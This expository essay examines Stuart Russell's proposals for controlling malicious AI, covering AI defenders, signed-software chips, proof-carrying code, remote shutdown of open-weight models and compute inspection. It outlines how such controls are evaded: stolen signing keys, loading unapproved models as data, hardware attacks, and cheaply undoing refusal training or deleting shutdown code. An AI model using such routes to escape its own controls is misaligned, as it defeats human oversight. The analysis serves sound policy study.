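As an alternative to police and treaties, Russell considers a suggestion from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), and others to use beneficial superintelligent systems to detect and destroy malicious ones. Russell agrees that people should use whatever tools they have, as long as they limit the effect on personal freedom. But he finds it "hardly reassuring" to imagine people huddling in bunkers while superintelligences fight, even if some of them are on humanity's side (p. 253).

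Russell objects that people could lose a great deal even if their own machine wins the battle. The plan also requires somebody to have built a safe superintelligence, so it can't replace a solution to the problem of control. And the defender would have to watch an enormous number of computers to find every malicious system. He would rather stop malicious AI before it starts running.

A contest that the American defense research agency DARPA finished in 2025 was a limited trial of the idea. Teams entered systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The organizers planted 70 flaws in widely used programs. The finalists' systems found 54 of them and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted.

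Results improved quickly in 2026. Early that year, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. In April the company announced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos found. Mythos could also write programs to exploit such flaws, so Anthropic held it back from general release and gave selected organizations time to repair their software first.

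This is closer to Russell's preference for early prevention than to his picture of a battle, because engineers repair the flaws before anyone attacks. It doesn't test whether one AI can find and destroy another. The advantage lasts only until attackers have an equally capable model.

Defenders also have to be very thorough. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 20% chance of finding each one. If defenders repair 95 of them, the attacker's chance of finding at least one of the rest is

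$$1-0.8^5\approx 67\%.$$

If they repair 99, it falls to 20%. The repairs then have to reach every user, and publishing them shows attackers where the flaws were. A hospital that takes a month to install an update may be in more danger during that month than it was before the update came out.

Better software also would not stop most of the fraud the FBI counted, because the victims sent the money themselves. AI could help by warning people about suspicious messages, but it would have to read the messages.

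### Chips that run only approved programs

In his July 2023 testimony, Russell conceded that none of his proposals for safer AI dealt with bad actors who deliberately run unsafe systems. He expected freely available models to make this more common, and wrote that policing the spread of software "seems to be essentially impossible." Advanced chips are easier to control because only a few companies can make them, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars.

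Russell therefore suggested that computers should run software only after confirming that it is safe. Most machines today run any software that they don't recognize as malicious.

The simplest check uses a digital signature, as web browsers already do. An approved developer calculates a short code, $H(f)$, from the program file $f$. Changing any part of the file would almost certainly change the code. The developer uses a secret key to turn the code into a signature $s$. The chip contains a matching public key $k$, which can test signatures but not create them. It recalculates the code and runs the file only if

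$$\mathrm{Verify}(k,H(f),s)=\text{true}.$$

Suppose a criminal obtains an approved model and retrains it to stop refusing harmful requests. Retraining changes the file, so the old signature no longer matches and the chip won't run it. A hospital that retrained the model to read X-rays would have the same problem, but it could ask for a new signature.

Whoever decided who may sign software would have great power. Russell prefers a version that avoids this, in which each program comes with its own proof of safety. It builds on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula described in 1997. The developer finds the proof, and the computer only has to check it, which is much easier. Necula and Peter Lee had already used the technique to prove, for example, that small programs for filtering network traffic read only the memory they may use.

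Anyone could then write software without permission, as long as they could prove it safe. But governments or chip makers would still have to write the definition of safety that the hardware applies. Until researchers can prove something useful about large models, the only practical check is a signature, which shows who approved a program but not that it is safe.

### Ways around the check

The hardware check defends against altered, stolen or home-made systems, but not against someone who lies to an approved one. A signature would not have stopped the extortionist who used Claude Code in 2025, because Claude is the kind of product that an approved company would sign.

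Defining what the chip should check is also hard. Many ordinary programs run other programs, as a web browser does when it opens a page containing code. If a chip approves a general tool for scientific calculation, someone could use the tool to load an unapproved model as if it were data. To prevent this, the chip would have to check the data as well, or restrict which calculations approved programs can do. Scientists and game developers would object, since their work relies on much the same arithmetic as AI.

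Attackers can also steal or reconstruct the keys. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, carried valid signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies. In 2010 hackers worked out the secret key for Sony's PlayStation 3, because Sony had reused a number that should have been different in each signature. They could then make the console accept programs Sony had not approved.

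Dalrymple and colleagues add that hackers have broken formally verified systems by attacking the hardware, since the proofs hold only if the hardware works as intended. They suggest chips that detect tampering and erase their own keys. They also propose chips that work only in certain places or for a limited time, or that can be switched off remotely. These features are much easier to specify than harmlessness, so engineers might be able to build them long before anyone can prove that a chatbot is safe.

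Unrestricted chips already in use would remain a problem for years. Buyers may also distrust the restricted chips, and a country that fears a foreign off switch has a strong reason to build its own chips without one. In July 2025 Chinese officials questioned the chip maker Nvidia about possible hidden controls in products it sold to China. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches and shouldn't have any, since hackers could exploit them. American legislators had proposed that exported AI chips be able to confirm their location, a much weaker control than Russell wants.

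### Copies that nobody can recall

Russell's December 2023 statement also covers open-weight models, which anyone can download. Every copy of such a model would have to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. But anyone who has a copy can delete that code, just as they can undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues undid that training in Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. Shutdown code would therefore work only on computers that block altered copies from running.

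Finding the copies isn't realistic either. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Once thousands of people have downloaded it, a law against it would mostly stop law-abiding people from using it.

A regulator could instead try to prevent the release of dangerous models, which is much easier to enforce because few organizations can train the most capable ones. But a ban would sacrifice the benefits of open models. Researchers can examine them, small companies can adapt them, and people can use them without sending private thoughts to a company or government. That last benefit matters to anyone who shares Russell's fear of an automated Stasi. The best argument for a ban applies to models that could help many people do enormous harm, which is a reason to test a model's dangerous abilities before releasing its weights.

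### States and inspectors

All of these rules require the cooperation of states that might prefer to exempt themselves. Russell hopes that a campaign against cybercrime would also spread the understanding that creating uncontrolled AI is suicidal. In May 2023, many leading researchers and company heads signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three witnesses at Russell's Senate hearing had signed it, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, whose company was building some of the most capable systems. People can believe that uncontrolled AI would be suicidal and still build AI because they expect to control their own.

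His comparison with pandemic organisms offers limited reassurance. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons in 1972, then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history, which included smallpox. The treaty had no system of inspection. Nuclear agreements have worked better, partly because inspectors can count materials and visit plants. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that proofs could similarly let rival countries confirm that an AI system meets an agreed specification without having to trust each other.

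Inspectors would still have to find systems that nobody had declared. Large data centers are fairly easy to find because they use a lot of electricity and thousands of specialized chips. But suppose a dangerous model needs 16,000 chips today, and better methods halve that number every year. The model would need 1,000 chips in four years and about 60 in eight, so inspectors would eventually have to search ordinary offices too.

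At that point, enforcement would require much of the surveillance that Russell warns about in chapter 4. A chip that checks programs locally and reports nothing would be far less intrusive than an agency that watches what everyone computes. But an agency would still need a way to find chips without the check, and a government that wanted to read its citizens' messages could use the search for illegal AI as an excuse.
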